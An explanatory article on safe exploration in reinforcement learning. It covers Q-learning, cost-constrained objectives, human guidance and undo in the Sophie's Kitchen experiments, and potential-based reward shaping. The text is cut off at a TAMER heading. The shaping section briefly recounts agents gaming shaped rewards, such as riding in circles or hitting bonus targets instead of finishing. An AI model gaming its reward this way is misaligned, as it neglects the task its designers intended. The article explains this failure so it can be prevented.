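# Human Guidance and Attention Cues in Reinforcement Learning: Their Effect on Safe Exploration

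## What are human guidance and safe exploration in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, observes what follows, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know well. Some of these actions cause damage, such as a robot arm hitting a person or a helicopter crashing. Safe exploration means keeping such damage rare or absent while the agent learns. People often already know what the agent would otherwise have to find out by accident, and they can guide it by pointing, advising, stepping in, praising or demonstrating.

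### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup from a kitchen counter to a table, past a stove with a hot ring. At each moment the kitchen is in a *state*, which includes where the robot stands and whether it holds the cup. The robot picks one *action* from a fixed list, such as stepping forward, stepping back or lowering its hand. The kitchen then moves to a new state and the robot receives a *reward*, say +10 when the cup reaches the table, −100 when the hand lands on the ring and 0 otherwise. The robot's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Textbooks describe the problem as a Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ) of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

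The robot starts without T and R and has to work from experience. One common way is to keep a table of *Q-values*. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward that follows if the robot takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, give the standard rule for improving these estimates, Q-learning, which changes one entry after every action:

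$$Q_{\text{new}}(s, a) = Q(s, a) + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad \text{where}\quad \delta = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s', b) - Q(s, a)$$

Here s is the state the robot was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and $s'$ the state it reached. The term with "max" is the highest Q-value among the actions b available in $s'$. The gap between the new estimate and the old one is δ, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it the update closes.

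Suppose every entry starts at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The robot steps forward from the stove and puts the cup on the table. The reward is 10 and the episode ends, so Q(stove, forward) becomes 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. On the next trip, the robot steps forward from the counter to the stove. It receives no reward, but the best entry at the stove is now 5, so Q(counter, forward) becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The value of the goal spreads backwards, one state at a time, to the actions that lead there.

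A robot that always took the action with the highest Q-value would never find out whether another action is better. The simplest remedy is the ε-greedy rule, under which the robot picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the best action known so far. In large problems, a neural network replaces the table of Q-values, but the update follows the same logic.

### Why exploration creates risk

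Before the first burn, the entry for lowering the hand at the stove is 0, the same as for every harmless action the robot has not tried, so nothing in the table distinguishes them. With five actions and ε = 0.1, random choice lowers the hand onto the ring on one visit in fifty. The update then reduces the entry to −50, and the greedy part of the rule avoids the action only from that point. The random part still selects it at the same rate, which will produce about twenty more burns over the next thousand visits unless the designer lowers ε.

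The robot can also choose the ring without any randomness. Many designers give a small penalty for every step to discourage dawdling. If each penalty is 1, the actions that the robot has tried without success soon have values below zero, while the untried ring still has a value of 0. The ring is now the best entry in the table, so a purely greedy robot chooses it.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, state that without prior knowledge, a model-free agent, which learns values or policies directly instead of building a model of how the world responds, will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. A neural network may generalize from one hot stove ring to another, but the agent must still touch the first. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same conclusion about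 states, since an agent exploring at random must visit a bad state before it can label it bad. They add that in high-risk settings no agent can avoid all such states without knowledge from some source other than its own interaction with the environment.

Simulation is one such source, and agents do most of their dangerous learning there. It works only to the extent that the simulator is accurate. Saunders and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate people well enough for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. Demonstrations are another source. Starting from them makes the agent's first policy much safer than a random one, but as the agent explores, it reaches states that the demonstrations didn't cover, where it knows no more than it did without them. *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors* (2023) compares the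 robot to an infant that puts harmful objects in its mouth while a parent keeps watch. The comparison is especially apt because the parent has to be present while the infant explores.

### When human input arrives

Writers often use "guidance", "advice" and "feedback" to mean the same thing. For safety, it is more useful to classify human input by when it arrives relative to the agent's action.

| Time of the input | Form | In the kitchen | Effect on the first burn |
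|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Demonstrations, recorded gaze | A person carries the cup past the stove several times while a camera records hands and eyes | Less likely in states that the recordings cover |
| Before an action | Attention cues, advice | A person points at the table | Less likely if the robot follows the cue and the cue leads away from the ring |
| At the action | Intervention | A person catches the arm | Does not happen, if the person is quick enough |
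| After an action | Evaluative feedback | A person presses a "bad" button | Too late for this burn |

Najar and Chetouani distinguish guidance, which informs the agent about future actions, from feedback, which informs it about past ones. They treat demonstrations separately from advice because demonstrating requires the teacher to be able to perform the task. They also found that "guidance" has several meanings. The broadest covers any teaching, a narrower one covers input that biases exploration, and the narrowest covers only suggesting a few of the possible actions.

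Attention cues are a form of human guidance, though they need not name an action. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes systems, such as the simulated cooking task Sophie's Kitchen, in which a user points out an object on a screen and the agent performs actions that lead to it. The agent needs some model of its surroundings to work out which actions lead to the object. Gaze can give the agent the same information with less effort from the person. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) lists attention as a separate form of human guidance, alongside evaluative feedback and preferences between two behaviours.

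In the intervention scheme of Saunders and colleagues, a person sees the state and the agent's proposed action. If the action is catastrophic, the person sends a safe one to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the reward. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses a variant in which the agent stays where it was and receives an extreme negative reward. Both methods teach the agent that an action is bad without letting it carry the action out. No other entry in the table offers this, but it requires a person to watch every step.

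*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines evaluative feedback as criticism of current or past behaviour that does not directly influence the next decision. In TAMER, an early system of this type, a person watches the agent and answers each action with yes or no. A "no" cannot undo a burn, but if it comes when the robot first reaches towards the stove, it may stop the robot before it touches the ring. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out that some algorithms delete an action from the agent's list once a person has called it bad, so feedback on the first attempt also acts as guidance on every later one.

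The same survey sorts methods by which part of the algorithm human input changes: the reward, the policy, the exploration process or the value function (the estimates of future reward). A single button press can change any of these, and which one it changes affects what the agent tries next.

### A limit on harm

The kitchen reward above mixes two things, delivering the cup and not burning the hand, and the −100 sets the exchange rate between them. That number is hard to choose. At −1, a robot that brushes the ring on every trip still earns 9 points a trip; at −10,000 it may learn to stay at the counter. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no designer can read the right penalty off a safety requirement before running the algorithm, and that the two should therefore stay separate. The standard way to separate them is the *constrained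 Markov decision process*, which adds to the ordinary one a cost function and a limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

At each step t, the agent receives a reward $r_t$ and incurs a cost $c_t$. It looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward over an episode of T steps, but only among policies whose expected total cost is at most d, a limit that a person chooses. In the simplest version, which Ray and colleagues use in their benchmark, $c_t$ is 1 when something unsafe happens at step t and 0 otherwise. With d = 0.1, the robot may burn its hand at most once in ten episodes on average.

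Because the limit applies to the average, an agent can meet it with one burn in each of ten episodes out of a hundred, or with ten burns in a single episode and none in the other ninety-nine. García and Fernández object that constraints of this kind depend heavily on the choice of threshold and do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. Ray and colleagues themselves address a different objection, that someone still has to write the cost function, so the formalism may only move the problem of specifying what people want from one function to another. They answer that human data can train a cost function just as it trains a reward function, and they conjecture that "do not strike a person" carries over between tasks better than most rewards do.

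Safe exploration depends on which policies must meet the cost limit, because an agent goes through thousands of them while it learns. If the limit applies only to the last one, a robot that burned its hand 400 times before learning to avoid the stove satisfies it as well as a robot that never touched the stove. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) require the policy $\pi_n$ of every training episode n to keep its expected cost at or below d. That includes the first episode, when the agent has learned nothing, so their guarantee assumes a cautious policy that is already safe when learning begins. Even this stricter requirement allows some harm. If d = 0.1 and each burn has a cost of 1, the robot could burn its hand about a hundred times in a thousand episodes. Saunders and colleagues in effect require d = 0 from the first episode, since they call an agent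 safe only if it never takes a catastrophic action in training, meaning one that the human overseer deems unacceptable under any circumstances.

### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning to cover safety during learning, deployment, or both, and divide its methods into two groups. Some methods change the objective. The agent may maximise its worst possible return instead of the average one, subtract a penalty for variance, or obey a constraint of the type just described. Others keep the objective and change how the agent explores, using either a measure of risk that makes dangerous actions less probable or outside knowledge in the form of initial values, demonstrations, or a teacher's advice.

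The categories overlap somewhat, as García and Fernández acknowledge, because an agent with a new objective will also explore differently. But the division still shows that most human input acts on exploration. Pointing at the table, for example, changes which actions the robot tries without changing its objective. García and Fernández therefore classify the work of Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, who built Sophie's Kitchen, as teacher advice, in the group where the teacher decides when to give it.

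García and Fernández say that some of the techniques they include were developed for other purposes but have properties that suit them to risky tasks, so inclusion alone does not make a technique a safety method. The evidence is sometimes indirect. They cite the winner of a 2009 helicopter control competition, whose algorithm started from copies of teachers' policies. Crashes carried a very large negative reward, so the highest total reward implied few crashes, but the contest judged performance after learning, not during it. They say advice can help by leading the agent towards promising states, which shortens learning, and by supplying safe actions at dangerous moments. Only the second addresses danger directly, while the first reduces harm only if shorter learning means less harm, which depends on how harm is counted.

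### Counting failures

Two quantities come first. *Total failures*, F, is the number of harmful events over the whole of training. The *failure rate*, p, is the number of harmful events per action. With N for the number of actions,

$$F = N \times p$$

Ray and colleagues recommend the rate, the sum of all costs in training divided by the total number of steps, because it includes every failure, not just those above the limit, and allows comparison between runs of different length. They call the choice "potentially controversial" and concede that a much longer run can "average away" harm done early on. They also say that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events, which holds when two runs have the same length. Successful human guidance shortens the run, so the two measures can move in opposite directions. The following numbers are invented.

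| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Actions until the robot has learned the task | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Failures per 1,000 actions | 2 | 3 |
| Total failures | 200 | 120 |
| Average damage per failure | 1 | 2 |
| Total damage | 200 | 240 |

Guidance cuts the number of actions to 0.4 times the unguided number and raises the rate of failures per action by a factor of 1.5. Total failures fall to 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 of the unguided figure, although each action is more dangerous. This could easily happen in the kitchen if a person keeps directing the robot to the cup and the table, which keeps it on the route past the stove. An unguided robot would spend much of its time wandering in harmless corners. Whether the guidance looks like a success or a hazard depends on whether only the total or only the rate is reported.

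The last two rows account for severity. A cost that is always 0 or 1 counts a spilled cup and a burnt hand as one failure each, so it can't reflect how bad each accident is. If guidance leads to fewer but worse accidents, total damage can rise while both the number of failures and the training time fall.

An agent can keep failing after the person stops guiding it. In the invented case, suppose the guided robot starts work after its 40,000 actions and continues at 3 failures per 1,000. By 100,000 actions it has 300 failures, against 200 for the robot that learned alone. Real agents also keep failing. In one comparison by Saunders and colleagues, a person blocked every catastrophe at the start of training and then stopped. After that, the agent received large penalties for catastrophes, but nobody prevented them. In the video game Pong, it learned to avoid them most of the time, but the catastrophe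 rate settled at a low level above zero. This happened because the agent forgot what it had learned about catastrophes as they became rare, and had to cause a few more to learn it again.

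## Does directing a learner's attention reduce its failures in training?

Directing a simulated robot's attention reduced its failures in the best-documented experiment. The robot failed 11.8 times on average while learning when people could point it towards objects, and 18.9 times when they could not. But with this guidance it also needed less than half as many actions, so it failed more often per action. The experiment is one of several that Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal ran at MIT with a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen. Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), gives the fullest account of these experiments.

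### A kitchen with disasters

Sophie is an animated robot who has to learn to bake a cake. She stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and the kitchen contains flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. She can turn left or right to the next location, pick up an object, put down the object she holds, or use it on another object in front of her. She can hold only one thing at a time. She must put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, put the batter in the tray and put the tray in the oven. One sequence that Thomaz lists takes 28 actions.

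Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs or the spoon in the oven, lead to a disaster state. Sophie then receives a reward of −1, the trial ends and everything returns to the shelf. Every other non-goal state gives a reward of −0.04, to encourage short sequences. Sophie learns by Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75. The player can send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, and the update uses it in the same way as a reward from the kitchen.

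Sophie fails often because her lessons don't carry over from one arrangement of the kitchen to another. A state records where she stands, where each object is, and what the bowl and tray contain. That gives 3 × 4⁵ × 5 × 3 = 46,080 combinations, although the rules exclude many of them. Suppose all entries start at 0 and she puts the eggs in the oven while the flour is on the shelf. The entry for that action drops to 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3. If the flour is on the table the next time, she is in a new state, where the entry for the same mistake is still 0.

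As with the untried stove ring, the small penalty for each step can give a harmless action Sophie has tried a lower value than a disastrous one she has not tried. This gap may not affect her choice, because it starts at only 0.012 and she chooses at random among the actions whose values are within a fixed margin of the best one.

### Players tried to steer with rewards

In the first study, 18 people trained Sophie with rewards alone. They dragged the mouse up to send a positive message and down to send a negative one, and could make the message about a particular object by clicking on it as they dragged. The instructions said that players could not tell Sophie what to do. The object messages had no special effect on her learning, because Thomaz had included them only to find out what people were trying to communicate.

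Fifteen of the 18 players rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. Thomaz counts these rewards as guidance because both objects start there empty and no useful sequence of actions returns them to that state. Such a reward can hardly be praise for something Sophie has just done. For eight players, fewer than half of the object rewards were for the last object she had used. Thomaz and Breazeal's *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, an earlier account of the same study, reports three kinds of answer from the interviews. Some players had used object rewards to show Sophie what to use next, others had tried this and thought it didn't work, and the rest did not understand what such a reward would mean.

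The second group was right. If Sophie has just put the spoon back on the shelf and the player rewards the bowl to make her take it next, the algorithm credits the reward to putting back the spoon. A reward of +1 raises that action's estimated value by about 0.3. This doesn't burn anything, but it teaches Sophie to value an unnecessary step, and the player's suggestion has no effect on her next choice. Many players eventually noticed this and used object rewards less.

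Players kept giving rewards in general. They averaged 0.77 rewards per action over a whole session, and the ratio rose over the first three quarters. On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive, and most players already favoured praise in the first quarter, when Sophie was still doing little right. Thomaz suggests that they treated her as a social being who needed encouragement. A second explanation, from the earlier account, is that Sophie did not react visibly to criticism, so players may have felt that she was ignoring it and stopped giving it.

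People tried to influence the learner's future actions with a signal meant for past ones. They wanted to act before the learner made a mistake, which matters for safety because guidance can't prevent a mistake that has already happened.

### How a mark changes the next action

Thomaz gave the players a separate way to do this. In the new version, a right click puts a yellow square around an object, and the instructions explain it as "Pay attention to this!" Each step of training then runs as follows:

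1. Sophie waits 1.5 seconds for a mark.
2. If the player has marked an object, she picks at random among the available actions that involve it. Otherwise, she picks from the actions with the highest Q-values.
3. She carries out the action, and the player has a moment to reward it.
4. She updates the Q-value of that action as before.

In symbols, if A(s) is the set of actions available in state s and g is the marked object, Sophie chooses with probability

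$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{1}{|A_g(s)|} \quad \text{for } a \in A_g(s), \qquad A_g(s) = \{a \in A(s) : a \text{ involves } g\}$$

This formula does not include the Q-values, so what Sophie has already learned has no influence on a guided choice. A mark does change what Sophie experiences, and Sophie learns from the result in the usual way. Thomaz and Breazeal defend this design by arguing that guidance and reward are different messages. A person who points is trying to influence which action is chosen, so the signal should affect that choice and not the evaluation of past actions.

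Sophie usually has less freedom than "at random" suggests. When her hands are empty, the only thing she can do with an object in front of her is pick it up. When she is holding the flour and the bowl is in front of her, the only action that involves the bowl is to use the flour on it. Taken literally, the rules allow one action for any object she is not holding. A mark therefore works almost like a command, and she will carry it out even if her own experience has given the action a low value.

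Players could not mark a location, though, and Sophie noticed a mark only on an object at the place she was facing, so they could not tell her which way to turn. When she stands at the shelf holding the eggs, one turn takes her to the table and the other to the oven. If she ends up at the oven and it is empty, she can turn left, turn right, or put down the eggs, which causes a disaster. If she values the three actions equally, she has a one in three chance of choosing the disaster. The player cannot lead her away by marking an object. If she registers a mark on the eggs, the disaster becomes more likely, because putting them down is the only action there that involves them.

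The yellow square helps Sophie find the right ingredient, but it does little at the moment of greatest danger. The player can still send a negative reward when she turns towards the oven with the eggs. In this version, that reward lowers the value of the turn, so she is less likely to repeat it on a later visit, but it does not make her turn back.

### Two tests of guidance

Thomaz first tested the method herself. She trained 10 agents with guidance and 10 without, on a shortened task that left out the stirring. She rewarded or criticised every action in both conditions, and in the guided condition she also marked the right object at every opportunity. With guidance, average failures fell from 4.4 to 2.3 and average actions from 151.5 to 92.6. Thomaz presents this as a theoretical best case, which makes sense because she had designed the algorithm and knew exactly what it needed.

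The second test used ordinary players and the full task. Thomaz recruited new people for the guided version and compared them with a group who could only give rewards. Judging from the statistics, there were 28 players in all. With guidance, failures per player fell from 18.89 to 11.8, actions from 816 to 368, and trials from 28.5 to 14.6. Sophie visited 63 different states instead of 124, and the share of time Sophie spent in useful states rose from 60.3% to 72.4%. A state counted as useful if it was on some route to the cake that repeated no state and was at most 25% longer than the shortest route. Every comparison in both tests had a p-value of .01 or less on a one-tailed t-test.

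These are large improvements, and Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, present them as such. The thesis gives no failure rates, but dividing its averages produces rough ones:

| Trainer | Guidance | Failures | Actions | Failures per 100 actions (calculated) | Trials that failed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | No | 4.4 | 151.5 | 2.9 | 69% |
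| Expert | Yes | 2.3 | 92.6 | 2.5 | 51% |
| Ordinary players | No | 18.89 | 816.44 | 2.3 | 66% |
| Ordinary players | Yes | 11.8 | 368 | 3.2 | 81% |

Both failure rates fell for the expert but rose for the ordinary players, whose rate per action increased by about 39%. The ordinary players' total failures still dropped because training was much shorter. With 0.45 times as many actions and 1.39 times as many failures per action, there were about 0.62 times as many failures overall.

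### Did guidance make each action more dangerous?

The length of the sessions may explain much of the rise. A learner fails mostly at the beginning. If two learners make the same early mistakes and one then bakes ten perfect cakes, that learner will have the lower failure rate, although it was never more careful.

The players decided when to stop, and the unguided ones continued for longer after Sophie had succeeded. Subtracting failed trials from the total leaves 9.6 trials for the average unguided player and 2.8 for the average guided one. Almost all of these must be successes, because a trial ends in a disaster or a cake unless the player quits partway through. Nearly all the failures came before the first cake (18.7 of 18.89 without guidance and 11.0 of 11.8 with it). The unguided average therefore includes many more successful trials after the first cake than the guided one does.

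As a rough calculation, if every successful trial took 28 actions, removing those trials would leave about 3.5 failures per 100 actions without guidance and 4.1 with it, a much smaller difference. If a successful trial took 44 actions, which is plausible for a learner who still wanders, the difference would vanish. This assumes that successes took equally long in both groups, and they may not have. Still, the expert's figures fit the same explanation. Her agents had about two successful trials in each condition, so the sessions were comparable in that respect, and guidance lowered the failure rate.

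Failures after the first cake are harder to explain this way. Guided agents averaged about 0.8 of them and unguided agents about 0.2, although the unguided agents continued for several more trials. If every player baked at least one cake, roughly a third of the guided group's later trials failed, compared with about one in fifty for the unguided group. These numbers are so small that one or two careless players could have produced them. Another possible explanation is that guided agents had seen only half as many states. Because the agent learns separately for each arrangement of the kitchen, a guided agent would have learned less about what to avoid outside its usual route.

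The guided choice may also contribute to the failures, because it ignores what Sophie has learned. A player can mark an object in a state where the resulting action has already led to a disaster, and she will repeat that action. This must cause some failures when players make mistakes. It can't be the only cause, because the expert used the same rule and her agents failed less per action, though she presumably marked the wrong object less often. Also, the disasters that Thomaz mentions happen when Sophie puts something in the oven, and a mark leads to that only if it is on the object in her hand.

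An indirect effect seems more likely. Guidance gets ingredients into Sophie's hands quickly, but then she has to turn without help. An unguided Sophie probably spends more time at the shelf picking things up and putting them back, where she makes no progress but also cannot put anything in the oven. If so, guidance would raise the failure rate even when every mark was correct. Testing this would require sorting the disasters in the game logs by what Sophie was holding and whether a mark had come just before.

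Dividing average failures by average actions gives more weight to players with long sessions. If one player has 10 failures in 200 actions and another has 10 in 1,000, their rates are 5 and 1 per 100, which average 3, but dividing total failures by total actions gives 1.7. The thesis averages also don't show how rates varied between players, so there is no way to tell whether the rise from 2.3 to 3.2 is larger than chance would produce. Thomaz doesn't describe assigning these players to the two versions at random, though she does describe random assignment for a later study.

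The drop in total failures is better supported, because the guided group also had 41% fewer failures before the first cake, a count that does not depend on how long a player continued afterwards. After training, Sophie had to bake a cake without help, but Thomaz's comparison of the two groups does not include failures in that test, so it does not show whether a guided agent is safer once it works alone.

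### Reversing an action after criticism

Another change to the game, which Thomaz calls "undo", comes closer to solving the problem at the oven. When a player sends a reward below −0.25, Sophie updates her Q-value as usual and then reverses her last action if she can. She turns back the way she came, puts down what she picked up, or picks up what she put down. She cannot reverse the use of one object on another, so she cannot take the eggs back out once they have gone in with the flour.

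Under the new rule, criticism of the last action also guides the next one. If Sophie turns towards the oven with the eggs in her hand, a quick red message makes her turn straight back to the shelf. Without the rule, the message would have changed only her later behaviour.

Thomaz tested undo online with 97 people, whom she assigned to the versions at random. She shortened the task by removing the spoon and the bowl, so Sophie only had to put flour and eggs in the tray and the tray in the oven. The results were as follows, again with rates calculated from the averages:

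| | Ordinary feedback | With undo |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in training | 6.94 | 4.37 |
| Actions in training | 255.68 | 224.2 |
| Failures per 100 actions (calculated) | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Failures before the first cake | 6.4 | 3.87 |
| Actions before the first cake | 208.86 | 164.93 |
| Failures per 100 actions before the first cake (calculated) | 3.1 | 2.3 |

Failures fell significantly (p < .001), but the fall in total actions was not significant (p = .095). The failure rate also fell in the period before the first cake, so the result does not depend on how long players kept Sophie working once she was skilled. These results are stronger evidence of a real gain in safety per action than either test of guidance provides.

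Undo should lower the rate because reversing an action is always safe. The kitchen is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. Reversing an action therefore returns Sophie to the state she just left, which cannot be a disaster because a disaster would have ended the trial. Following a mark is not always safe, since it can lead her to an action she has never tried.

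Guidance by ordinary players cut total failures by 38% and undo cut them by 37%, but in different ways. Guidance shortened training enough to outweigh the higher failure rate. Undo shortened training by only 12%, and most of its improvement came from the lower failure rate. The tasks and players differed, so these results don't show which method is better.

Thomaz recommends undo for robots that need to avoid failures while learning, but outside a simulation, a robot can't always return to its previous state. It can reverse some actions, such as turning toward an oven, but not others, such as cracking an egg. The person also has to send the criticism before Sophie takes the next step and lets go of the eggs.

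### From the simulated kitchen to robots

In 2011, Halit Bener Suay and Sonia Chernova tested the combination of rewards and guidance on a real robot. They reported that guidance shortened learning and helped more as the number of states grew. The second finding makes sense if guidance works mainly by keeping a learner out of irrelevant states, as it did in the kitchen. But these findings concern learning speed, so they don't establish whether guidance prevents damage. A robot that learns in half the time may well have fewer accidents in total, but the kitchen figures show that faster learning doesn't imply that each action is safer.

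Leonardo, a humanoid robot at MIT, learned under looser guidance than Sophie because it had to find things worth learning for itself instead of being given one fixed task. Thomaz and Breazeal's *Robot Learning via Socially Guided Exploration* describes the robot's two internal drives, novelty and mastery, which each have a value between 0 and 1. Both start at 0.5 and tend to drift to 0.

Any change in the world raises the novelty drive for 30/f seconds, where f is the number of times Leonardo has now seen that change, so the first occurrence raises it for 30 seconds and the third for 10. The mastery drive is the average success rate of the tasks that the robot could start from the current state. The two drives determine which of three behaviours is likely to come next. When novelty is high, the robot creates a new task whose goal is the latest change. When mastery is low and it knows a relevant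 task, it practises that task. When novelty is low or mastery is high, it explores by trying actions on the objects around it.

A person can influence which object Leonardo attends to by pointing or by turning their head toward it. Saying "Leo, try to..." with an action and an object makes him more likely to try that action on that object. Naming a result, such as an open box, encourages him to turn it into a task. He also uses facial expressions and glances to show the person what he is doing.

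Thomaz and Breazeal tested the system with a toy box and compared Leonardo's first 50 actions in a session alone with his first 50 in a session with a partner from outside the research team. Pressing the box switched its colour between green and red. A slide to the right opened it only when it was green, and a slide to the left closed it only when it was red. Alone, Leonardo formed four tasks, which were to make the box open, closed, green or red, but each remained tied to the location where he had learned it. With a partner he formed six, five of which followed from an action the partner had suggested. He also learned that he could make the box red whether the lid was open or closed. After the partner moved the box, he learned that neither turning it red nor opening it depended on its position.

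One session of each kind is enough to show how the mechanism works, but not how large the benefit is. Thomaz and Breazeal did not measure harm in either session, and by "failure" they mean only that Leonardo did not reach the task's goal. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so an action that broke the box would score the same as one that did nothing.

The drives would need some form of penalty before anyone could rely on them near real hazards, since a robot that seeks the unexpected has no reason to prefer a new colour to a broken hinge. A suggestion from the partner may not prevent damage either, because it makes an action more likely but Leonardo can still choose to practise a task he already knows.

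## How does human reward shaping change what an agent tries?

Extra reward makes some actions look better to an agent, so the agent tries them more often. Whether this makes the agent safer depends on where those actions lead. Researchers call this method *reward shaping*, and the players who could only reward Sophie were using it to steer her. It has a well-known failure, in which the agent collects the extra reward and neglects the task. A well-known mathematical remedy protects the policy that the agent should end up with, but it doesn't limit the damage the agent does while learning.

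### Rewards for going in circles

Suppose a robot can move back and forth between two places, A and B. From B it can also go on to a goal worth 1, which ends the episode. A teacher gives it 0.5 for each move from A to B, since that is progress, and nothing for the move back. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that starts at A and goes straight to the goal collects 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. A robot that goes back and forth forever collects 0.5 on every second move:

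$$0.5 + 0.9^2 \times 0.5 + 0.9^4 \times 0.5 + \dots = \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.81} \approx 2.63$$

Each of the teacher's rewards was sensible on its own, but together they make looping worth almost twice as much as finishing, so the robot becomes more likely to loop as it learns better.

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Klassen quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), a lecture on an earlier paper of the same name. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an agent in a boat race that learned to hit bonus targets along the track instead of heading for the finish. Human trainers can easily set up such loops because they tend to praise more than they criticise (69.8%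 of an average player's rewards in Sophie's Kitchen were positive).

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The paper behind Klassen's lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999), gives the remedy. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state. The extra reward for moving from s to $s'$ is then the discounted change in potential:

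$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To reward the move from A to B with 0.5 under this rule, the teacher can set Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 0.556, since 0.9 × 0.556 = 0.5. The reward for the move back is then 0.9 × 0 − 0.556 = −0.556. That move comes one step later, so its discounted value is −0.5, and the added rewards for each round trip sum to zero. Moving from B to the goal, where the potential is 0, also adds −0.556. The direct route is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.556) = 0.9, the same as without the added rewards.

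The potentials cancel in the same way along any route. Each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Only the starting state's potential remains, and it is the same whatever the agent does next.

The proof turns this into a statement about Q-values. Let Q* be the Q-values of the best policy and R the task's own reward. They satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma \max_b Q^*(s', b)\big]$$

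Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \underbrace{\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)}_{F} + \gamma \max_b \big(Q^*(s', b) - \Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

This is the first equation with R + F as the reward and Q* − Φ(s) as the Q-values. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Klassen points out that the identity holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal too. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of change can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the problem.

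### A goal beside a cliff

The theorem compares policies by their true long-run value, which an agent doesn't know until it has learned a great deal. Suppose a robot stands on a clifftop, ten steps along the edge from its goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10. Each move along the edge has a 5% chance that a gust will blow the robot into the sea, which gives a reward of -100 and ends the trip. A path one row inland is safe and takes only two extra steps. A robot that tries to make all ten moves along the edge will fall into the sea 40% of the time, so the best policy is to go inland.

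To speed up learning, the designer sets the potential to minus the number of steps to the goal. With γ close to 1, a step along the edge earns about +1 and a step inland about −1. If all Q-values start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, after one uneventful try of each the robot values the edge step at 0.5 and the inland step at −0.5, so it walks along the edge. When it falls, only the Q-value for that move drops, to about −50. On the next trip, it steps inland at that square. From the inland row, going forward and going back to the edge both bring it closer to the goal, so both earn about +1. It may well fall from several more squares before it settles on the inland row.

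This is consistent with the theorem. The inland route is still the best policy under the shaped reward, and the robot should eventually find it. The shaping rewards add up to the same total, about 10, whether a trip ends at the goal or in the sea, because the potential has to be 0 once a trip is over.

A different potential would prevent most of the falls. If the designer lowers the potential of every edge square by 5, stepping inland earns about +4 and stepping back to the edge earns about −4. The theorem also covers this potential, so the best policy is unchanged. Unlike the previous designer, this one knew about the cliff and accounted for it in the potential.

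Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no extra reward but starts with Φ(s) added to each of its Q-values. The two agents behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as greedy and ε-greedy agents do. For the robot at the stove, the potential therefore raises or lowers the Q-values for touching the hot ring and stepping forward by the same amount. Even if the potential is well informed and makes the robot reluctant to approach the stove, it gives no warning about which action burns once the robot is there.

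Wiewiora adds that the choice of potential affects how long the agent takes to find the goal. Starting values that are too low can make the search exponentially long, while optimistic ones keep it manageable in a deterministic world. But optimistic values also draw the agent to actions it has not yet tried, and the hot ring may be one of them. His note doesn't discuss this risk.

In the experiments of Ng, Harada and Russell, potentials based on distance or on subgoals greatly reduced learning time. The tasks were grid worlds with a one-point penalty for each step and no hazards, so there were no accidents for shaping to prevent.

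### TAMER: predicting approval

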